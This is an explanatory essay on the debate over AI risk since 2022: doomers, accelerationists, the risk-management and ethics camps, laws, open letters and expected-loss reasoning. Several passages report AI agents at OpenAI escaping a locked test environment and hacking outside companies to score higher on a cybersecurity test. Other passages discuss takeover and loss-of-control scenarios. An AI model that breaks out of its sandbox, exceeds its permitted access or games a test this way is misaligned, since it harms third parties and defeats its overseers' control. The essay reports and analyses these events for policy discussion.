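# Is AI risk a "doomer" concern or a mainstream policy priority? How officials and technologists have argued it since 2022

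## The three positions and the words used for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that normally require human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians, officials and technologists have argued over whether more capable AI could do severe harm, and whether that possibility is a fringe fear or an ordinary matter for government. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure, while an existential risk is a risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. Either could happen if people use AI as a weapon, or if AI systems act outside human direction and nobody can reliably stop or correct them, which specialists call loss of control.

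Most of the worry is about frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about what may follow them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do whatever humans can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### Three questions

An accelerationist holds that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing development causes more harm than AI itself. A doomer thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The word is usually derogatory, and many people who are called doomers reject it. Someone who takes the risk-management position wants AI development to continue while government measures and limits its worst outcomes, as it does with other hazards.

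| Position | How likely is disaster? | What would slowing down cost? | What should government do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Very unlikely | A great deal, in growth, cures and national advantage | Remove obstacles and leave the rest to markets |
| Doomer | Likely | Little, compared with extinction | Halt the most advanced AI or control it strictly, across borders |
| Risk-management | Uncertain, perhaps unlikely | Enough that controls should be narrow | Test, monitor and prepare, and step in where the worst outcomes are at stake |

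*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares two manifestos from opposite ends of this argument. The doomer text is *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose staff expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to wipe out humanity and want an international effort to halt or strictly regulate its development. The accelerationist text is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve any material problem and treats regulators as an impediment. People write manifestos to state a position in its starkest form, so the comparison describes the two extremes better than the views between them.

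People who hold the middle position still disagree a good deal. Jeremie Harris runs Gladstone AI, a small firm that wrote a risk assessment for the US State Department. In an interview, GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, he spoke of risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, but said the question was how to put common-sense safeguards in place, not how to stop AI development. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, also wants government to adapt as it goes, with pilot programmes, mandatory reviews and rules that expire. But while Harris starts from the worst case, Frazier complains that legislators have focused on "edge cases", among them reports that AI will be ungovernable by 2027, and neglected the dull work of adjusting schools, courts and licensing boards.

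The three answers also don't have to go together. Suppose a rule costs C and would cut the probability of a disaster from p₀ to p₁, and the disaster would do harm L. On a plain cost-benefit view, the rule is worth having when (p₀ − p₁) × L is greater than C, so p₀ alone does not determine whether to support it. Someone who puts p₀ at 1% may strongly support a rule they expect to halve it, because L is so large, while someone who puts p₀ at 50% has no reason to support a rule they expect to change nothing.

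Two US senators, the Republican Rob Portman and the Democrat Gary Peters, took the low-probability view in 2022 but still wanted the government to act. Their committee's press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, promoted a bill to prepare for "unlikely yet catastrophic events like AI systems gone awry". Many accelerationists argue that even if the danger were real, competing developers in a free market would contain it better than a central regulator. Someone could accept that argument and oppose regulation while still thinking a catastrophe likely.

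Being alarmed about AI does not stop people from building it either. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes frontier AI models, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. Schneier and Sanders (2023) had already remarked in *AI Risks* that many of the researchers who warned of extinction were going "full steam ahead".

### Where the words came from

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler apparently coined the expression in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It stayed shorthand among the forum's readers and some AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, began to warn the public. Estimates now range from zero (Andreessen)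 to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder), with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at under 0.01% and Bengio at 20%.

Some of these people are answering different questions. In 2023 Paul Christiano, later head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave a chance of about 50% that humanity will have irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% that AI will take over. Hinton also has two figures, over 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% all things considered. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) argues that the term is ambiguous, unpersuasive and has become a sign of group membership. A reader of that post added an objection more relevant to policy, that because a p(doom) is not conditional on what anyone does about AI, people come to treat it as fixed when regulation might raise or lower it. In the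 inequality above, a p(doom) corresponds to p₀ and gives no value for p₁.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), began on Twitter, where a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022, as The New Atlantis reported in *Tech Strikes Back*. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI risk among its main causes. The founders of e/acc were hostile to effective altruism from the start. In a live discussion in March 2023, transcribed on diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Beff recalled that they had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety".

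Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the reasoning that July, starting from physics. Living matter organises itself to capture energy from its surroundings, and on their reading the universe favours whatever captures more. They see intelligence as a faster version of the same process, and capitalism as another, because markets move resources towards whoever makes most use of them. Their case against regulation borrows a theorem from biology, under which the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. They argue that regulators suppress variance and rely on crude models of a system too complex to predict, and that an error at the top of a hierarchy affects everyone below.

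The analogy is weakest on the point in dispute, because trial and error improves a population that survives its errors, and the fear about AI is of an error that no one survives. Part of the e/acc reply is to change what counts as a loss. The same two writers profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", so in their view a future in which machines replace humans need not be a disaster. Many accelerationists don't make this argument. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the wider camp as arguing from innovation and geopolitical advantage, and those arguments don't depend on thermodynamics.

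"Doomer" spread as a label that people used for their opponents. E/acc supporters applied it, along with "decel" (for decelerationist), to people who wanted to go slower, and by late 2023 it had reached the headlines. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* appeared the week after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* applied the label broadly enough to include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He is its first example because he has publicly warned about the technology his company sells.

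By 2025 officials were using the word "doomer" too. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted him in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, for which Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Lovely wrote that many people given the label prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety. Some also thought their critics had misunderstood their claim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told him that it "isn't about imminence", so a disappointing model does not refute it. A simpler reason to reject the word is that it suggests resignation, while people who campaign for a law to prevent a disaster evidently think they can still prevent it.

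### The AI-ethics camp

Another group wants regulation and doubts the extinction claim. Schneier and Sanders, who largely side with this group, call its members reformers, while others use the terms "AI ethics" or "critical AI scholarship". Reformers focus on harm that has already happened: policing tools that harm people of colour most, software that marks down women's résumés, and traumatic, low-paid work done by contractors in Kenya for OpenAI. They tend to think technologists overstate the speed of AI progress. Lovely noted that they have often dismissed AGI as science fiction or as a scam that distracts from immediate threats.

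A scale from fast to slow would place this camp near the doomers, since both want rules, but the camp is closer to the accelerationists on the likelihood of extinction. Its main concern is who holds power over a system and who bears the harm, which has little to do with speed. The Distributed AI Research Institute, whose research philosophy Oldenburg and Papyshev chose to represent the camp, wants communities to be free to refuse a harmful system even where engineers could build it. Some scholars in the camp go further and doubt that reform can work, because they think the harms are too deeply rooted in existing institutions.

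National-security arguments don't fit the line any better. Schneier and Sanders put them in a separate faction, the "warriors", and describe concerns that terrorists and criminals could get access to technologies of mass destruction and that the United States could lose an arms race to China. The same official can hold both concerns, even though the first is a reason for controls and the second is a reason for speed.

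### Before ChatGPT

Governments were writing about the long-term risks of AI before ChatGPT made AI a daily news subject. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 says that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, meaning AGI whose goals do not match human ones. The last two of the ten actions in its governance chapter were to coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety across government and to work with defence, security and research experts on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". These passages take up about one page near the end of a document of some sixty pages. The same chapter promises "the most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance in the world", and the government evidently saw no conflict between this aim and its concern about long-term risk.

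In the United States, Portman and Peters introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* on 23 June. It would have required the President to set up a committee of government departments and obtain expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk from all causes over the next 30 years, including very unlikely threats. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved an amended bill by voice vote on 3 August. In its report, the committee listed weapons of mass destruction, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes, and described the abuse of technologies such as AI as "one potential emerging risk".

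Congress enacted a revised version on 23 December, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, inside the annual defence bill. The U.S. Code now defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Its list of example threats includes "emerging technologies" but does not name AI. The law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk and report within a year, then every ten years, but it places no requirements on the companies that make AI.

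The third piece of evidence concerns AI alone. In October 2022 the State Department commissioned Gladstone to assess the dangers of "weaponized and misaligned AI", according to the firm's account, quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. (GZERO's introduction to the Harris interview gives November, but Harris himself said the commission came a month before ChatGPT's release.) The work cost $250,000, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), and involved interviews with more than 200 people. The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (2024), by Harris, Harris and Beall, became public in March 2024 and warned of catastrophic risks up to and including human extinction.

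The report's first page says that its views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government, though news reports made much of the department's name. Harris told GZERO that OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 had led him and his colleagues to expect a sharp acceleration in AI. They went on to brief officials about it, and a year before ChatGPT they "happened upon a team" at the department that saw why larger models mattered. The commission is therefore good evidence that one team of officials wanted an answer before ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence of what the department believed. David Bader, a data scientist whom TheStreet asked about the findings, saw both "a lot of hype" and real threats in them.

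The main events from 2022 to 2026 run as follows.

- May 2022: Beff Jezos announces effective accelerationism.
- October 2022: the State Department commissions Gladstone's assessment.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- December 2022: Congress enacts the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.
- March and May 2023: researchers and executives sign open letters on AI risk.
- October and November 2023: Biden signs his executive order, and Britain hosts the Bletchley summit on AI safety.
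- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- January 2025: Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's order.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a safety law for frontier models.
- June 2026: Trump signs an order that provides for a 30-day security analysis of the most powerful models before general release, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

### Five tests of "mainstream"

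People who disagree about whether AI risk is mainstream often mean different things by the word. "Mainstream" can refer to at least five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Official recognition means that a government acknowledges the risk in its own name. The evidence is in strategies, executive orders, summit declarations and legislators' recorded statements. A contractor's report does not count, even if the government paid for it. Britain met this test in 2021 with one sentence, which shows how little a government needs to say to meet it.

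Dedicated institutions require more commitment from a government. The test is whether the government has set up bodies to study or reduce severe AI risk. The evidence is their mandates, budgets and staff, and whether they outlast a change of government.

Binding law means duties that someone can enforce. The evidence for it is the text of enacted statutes. A bill that fails or that a governor vetoes is evidence of support and opposition, but not of binding law. The harm legislators meant to address also matters. A statute against biased hiring software is a success for the ethics camp, but it is not evidence that legislators were acting on extinction risk. The American act of 2022 addresses catastrophic risk but binds only the government.

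Surveys are a better guide than public statements to what officials and experts believe, because a politician may stress or dismiss a danger for effect. Survey results still depend on who answered and how the researchers worded the question.

Public salience is how high AI risk ranks among the issues people act on. A poll in which most respondents agree that AI could be dangerous measures belief rather than salience. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the most important problems or to rank AI against jobs, prices and health care. Experiments that vary the wording of questions can show how firmly people hold their answers.

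Published arguments and spending on lobbying and elections also bear on these tests, but only indirectly. The arguments show what a position is and how good the reasons for it are, but not how many people hold it. The spending shows how much the donors think is at stake, and may help explain why a government that recognises a risk does not legislate.

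## What technologists and their critics have written

### Calls to slow down

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. They argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody could reliably understand or control, and that a pause would give them time to agree on shared safety rules. No leading laboratory paused. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, but Elon Musk was almost the only head of an AI company to do so, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a guide to such statements.

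Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Bengio, Russell and Hinton. The statement put more emphasis on extinction than the March letter had, but unlike the letter, it asked for no restrictions, so a chief executive could sign it and start training a larger model the same week. The signatures are good evidence that these executives would publicly call extinction a serious possibility, but not that they would give anything up to avoid it.

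The Future of Life Institute released another letter in 2025, this one against building superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The letter had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered it.

Employees of the AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Their argument runs as follows.

1. The leading AI companies may be close to automating AI research.
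2. If they succeed, AI capabilities may grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.
3. Society may therefore need to buy time for security measures and oversight.
4. Competition discourages every company and every country from slowing down alone.
5. Nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier at once.
6. So the US government should support an international effort to develop those tools.

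Reports of the number of signatories differ because the list kept growing. It had 1,134 entries on the day of release, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Willison gave 1,324 at the start of August. Mowshowitz also quoted an estimate that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had signed. The headcounts come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough, but the signatories were clearly a small minority. Many were senior, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

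Nearly every premise in the letter is hedged with "may", but the hedging does not undermine the conclusion, because a person who puts the chance of runaway AI research at 5% can still want a brake to exist. The hedging annoyed Nate Soares of MIRI, who called the letter "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would not begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. Other critics see any such agreement as the beginnings of international tyranny. Their worry bears on the argument because the conclusion only follows if the brake itself does little harm, and a mechanism that could slow every laboratory in the world would give considerable power to whoever controlled it.

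On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went beyond preparation and called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July. Its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the internet. They then hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nobody was hurt and the losses were small. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents with the same disposition could, in 6–12 months, take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds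 of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

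Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, giving evaluators access. This does not slow anything down, but without it nobody outside a company could check a promise to slow down. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported that Amodei wanted Washington to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators too, and to grant an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Amodei also argued that if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

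The other company heads replied within hours, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded the times. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Berkowitz wrote that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 letter. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was right but the details needed working through. Of the three, only Altman promised anything specific. President Trump rejected the idea the next day and complained of "negative forces".

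Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver, and by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) raised a different objection. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself, especially if led by the company that was winning the race.

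### The accelerationist case

Marc Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, between the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. The passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote make roughly this argument.

1. "Everything good is downstream of growth."
2. Growth can come from more people, more resources or better technology, and only technology has no limit.
3. AI multiplies intelligence, and so speeds up technology in general.
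4. Markets find good uses for technology better than regulators do.
5. So slowing AI down does great harm, and governments should get out of its way.

Andreessen described deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented as a form of murder. He also listed "risk management", along with existential risk and tech ethics, among the ideas he thought had demoralised society, so he was attacking the middle position as well as the doomers.

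Many people who want controls on AI accept most of these premises. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and says in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of controls disagree with an assumption the five steps leave out, that a disaster is very improbable or that slowing down would not prevent it. Unless one of these is true, the lives saved by faster growth do not outweigh the risk. Andreessen puts the probability of disaster at zero, and without some such figure the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

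David Sacks made several checkable claims in the August 2025 post in which he declared the doomer narratives wrong. He argued that doomers had expected a single model to improve itself rapidly and leave its rivals behind. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, reports that Sacks instead saw five American companies overtaking each other with models of similar ability. Sacks also thought that open models, which anyone can download and modify, offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and that specialised applications would divide the work among them. He wrote that models still needed heavy prompting and checking, and were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

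His description of the market has held up well, though he may have underestimated open models. No company has taken a commanding lead, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that a Chinese open model, Kimi K3, reached frontier-level performance in July 2026.

Later events have undercut his reassurance about self-improvement. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. By that summer, an unreleased OpenAI model had produced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI was overhyped. The Hugging Face break-in also bears on his remark about objectives, though less decisively than it may seem, because the agents were still trying to score well on a test that people had given them. But they chose to attack outside companies to do so, which nobody had asked them to do, so a model can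 do something its developers would have forbidden without having a purpose of its own.

Lichtenberg countered Sacks on jobs with a survey in which layoffs jumped 140% in July 2025, with nearly half of them linked to AI and "technological updates". One month of stated reasons for layoffs is weak evidence either way, and job losses were never the core of the doomer claim.

Sacks saw competition between several companies as a safeguard because it prevents any one of them from gaining unchecked dominance. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" gave "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company can slow down alone. Both can be right, since competition between equals reduces the danger of one company taking control but increases the pressure to cut corners.

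By July 2026, some of the strongest arguments against restriction were about safety. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that open models give cybersecurity defenders better tools. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented wide access to "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future in which a few companies and governments control everything. Both men feared concentration and wanted to spread the technology, though neither argued that powerful AI is harmless. Amodei, by contrast, wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips going to China. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, with voluntary tests that might later become binding.

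### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They reject the view, shared by doomers and accelerationists, that AI will soon become something like a new and superior species.

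Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating three stages that people often confuse. Researchers invent methods, companies turn methods into applications, and people and organisations adopt the applications. Methods can improve very quickly while the other two stages remain slow, because applications need testing in the real world and organisations have to rearrange their work. Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so they conclude that society will have time to adapt. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

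Much of their evidence is historical. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before they raised measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. They also looked at about 50 uses of software to make predictions about people, such as their criminal or insurance risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. There was good reason for caution, as a widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

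They therefore advise governments to reduce uncertainty by gathering evidence and to build resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures designed to contain a superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because the likely harms would then be those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

The evidence on adoption is good, but it is a weaker answer to people worried about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor described what they regarded as the median outcome and did not put probabilities on others, whereas the case for acting on downside risk concerns outcomes much worse than the median. The July 2026 break-in also counts against the premise that risks come mainly from deployment. The agents attacked other companies while still being tested inside OpenAI, and slow adoption by hospitals and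 factories does not protect against a laboratory accident.

### The distraction objection

Critics in the AI-ethics camp object instead that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms AI is already causing. In June 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru pointed out that some of the people issuing the warnings were also investing heavily in AI companies. A *Nature* editorial the same year argued that the doomsday story encourages an AI race between countries and gives a small group of executives too much say over regulation.

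In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm into explicit premises. One is that such talk has four effects: it raises hype and investment, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate the policy debate, leads companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. Another is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harm. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention away from anything.

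They concluded that the claims were "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was the simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Executives were prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives had also dominated discussion of their industries, usually by playing risks down. They found little sign that companies consistently steered discussion to the future. Google, for example, had withdrawn an image generator after complaints about biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Among politicians, Governor Newsom of California had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Attention to present harms does not always come at the expense of future ones, since regulating today's systems can also reduce later dangers.

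They conceded that concerns about bias and extinction can compete. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Readers can judge the reasoning for themselves, but the evidence is thin in places. Much of it comes from one 2023 review of search trends, funding and policy, and the rest from a handful of examples. One of these, Newsom's veto, was soon out of date because he signed SB 53 the following year. The analysis is strongest on causation, where critics had often assumed what they needed to show. It is weaker on Gebru's point about who gets listened to, because a state can pass a law on deepfakes while the same few executives still have the best access to ministers. Researchers have since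 tested in experiments whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms.

The same paper criticizes two other popular objections. One is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness or malice. Governments could then reduce the danger by tackling those failings, which they have reason to do anyway, and would have little need to study takeovers by superintelligent machines. Swoboda and colleagues replied that working out which failings matter may itself require studying takeover scenarios. They added that the objection could be trivial, because if every accident counts as human failing, advice to reduce human failing gives no practical guidance.

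The other objection is that people will have many chances to stop. They can refuse to build a dangerous system, withhold weapons from it, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker put the first option simply: "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off, though by 2023 he had come to regard AI as an existential risk, mainly through deliberate misuse. The paper answers that the later chances may be illusory, since a superintelligence would be good at persuasion and planning and could get resources without our help. That follows almost from the definition of superintelligence, so it will not persuade anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the concept. The earlier chances are more promising, but they exist only if people can act on them. "Pacing the Frontier"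 made this point, and its signatories thought the world lacked the tools.

### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one manifesto for each camp, from MIRI, Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute. They examined the future each manifesto depicts, its view of the present social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

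The differences on the first three were wide. On choice, they argue that each of the three texts treats the future as largely fixed unless society adopts the remedy it proposes, whether a global off-switch, free markets or power for marginalised communities. They see the same habit in government policy. The EU's AI Act, for instance, sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and Biden's executive order used a threshold of computing power, 10²⁶ operations, as a proxy for danger. They recommend that governments monitor what AI does in practice and adjust.

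"Determinism" seems too strong a word for some of this, because a writer who predicts disaster unless governments act thinks people can choose. The method may also have produced part of the result. People write manifestos to call for urgent action, so a sample of only manifestos will contain many turning points. With one text per camp, the comparison cannot show how much a camp's members disagree, how many there are, or whether their views have changed. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their work as a snapshot and say it does not establish how such ideas reach policymakers.

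### Who changed position

Amodei has given the longest explanation for changing his position. In his September essay, he wrote that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because people could have done little with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, he argued, and studying their dangers was like doing human psychology on bacteria. By 2026 he considered them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believed that another year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the earlier inequality, he had raised his estimate of p₀ − p₁, the reduction in risk from a slowdown, as well as his estimate of p₀. This is his own account, written three years later, but someone with no stake in Anthropic could still assess his reasoning.

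Amodei's position moved unevenly. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism", meaning both quasi-religious thinking about risk and fatalism, and complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated in 2023 and 2024. In February Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train any model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). By June the company was saying that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, in a passage that Lawfare quoted. By 2 September it had paused some of its own training after hacks by rogue agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).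 In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI building its own successors, but still described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023 but not the pause letter. He called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its own training as a result. But the break-in can't fully explain his openness to slowing AI development. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that he and his chief scientist had called for an international organisation able to slow frontier development in June, a month before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The break-in more clearly changed Mowshowitz's view. He had long worried about extinction but had thought it premature to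 force laboratories to slow down, and afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt.

Musk's statements in 2026 were close to the letter he signed in 2023, although he had built his own AI company in between.

Sacks kept his position and, on the night Amodei's essay came out, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to shape the rules for their own advantage.

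## The reasons officials give for acting on a disaster they may think unlikely

Officials who want to act on AI risk have to explain why a government should spend money and effort on preventing a disaster that they may themselves think improbable. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia who enrolled for a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies, gave the usual answer. He said that as long as thoughtful people like Hinton worried about the end of humanity, nobody should ignore it, because even with "just a one in a 1000 chance, one in a 1000 happens".

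### The expected-loss argument

Beyer's remark is an application of the earlier cost-benefit rule, with the fall in probability, p₀ − p₁, split into two factors. A measure is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of disaster, r is the share of that probability that the measure removes, and L and C are still the loss and the cost.

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If the chance of extinction is one in 1,000, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 8.2 billion, or 8.2 million, and a measure that removes a tenth of the risk saves 820,000 lives in expectation. If the chance is one in ten million, the same measure saves 82 lives in expectation. Only the probability differs between the two cases, and people's estimates of it vary by many orders of magnitude.

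Whether 82 lives are enough depends on C. C may include deaths caused by delay, since a slower AI industry may mean later cures, as Andreessen complained. For a rough estimate, suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the about 170,000 deaths that occur each day. Each day of delay would then result in 17,000 deaths. The last column of the table gives the longest delay a measure could cause and still save more lives than are lost to the delay.

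| Probability of extinction (p) | Expected deaths | Lives saved by removing a tenth of the risk | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.64 billion | 164 million | About 26 years |
| One in 1,000 | 8.2 million | 820,000 | About 48 days |
| One in 100,000 | 82,000 | 8,200 | About 12 hours |
| One in ten million | 820 | 82 | About 7 minutes |

The 20% is Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, given in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). The table treats catastrophic harm as extinction.

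The objection that delay leads to deaths is therefore sound, and it limits how long a delay the argument can justify, though it doesn't apply to measures that cause no delay. By Beyer's figure, removing the entire risk would justify a delay of only about 16 months. That would support holding a dangerous model back for a month of tests, but not a halt of several years.

Another complaint is that this kind of reasoning can justify anything if L is large enough. If someone also counts future generations, and expects a million times as many people as are alive today, the 82 lives in the bottom row become 82 million. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imagined mugger who has no weapon but promises a huge reward in exchange for your wallet. It is a good reason to distrust arguments from tiny probabilities, partly because the opposite policy will also have some tiny chance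 of averting a catastrophe. But one in 1,000 is not tiny, and Beyer did not appeal to future generations, so the complaint does not refute his version of the argument.

A more serious objection is that nobody knows p. Hinton himself has given two different figures. When Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, spoke about AI risk in October 2023, the engineering professor Lionel Tarassenko responded in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that extrapolation is "a very inexact process". One reply is that not knowing p is no reason to assume it is low. Anyone who puts p below one in ten million has to be extremely confident about systems that their own developers do not fully understand.

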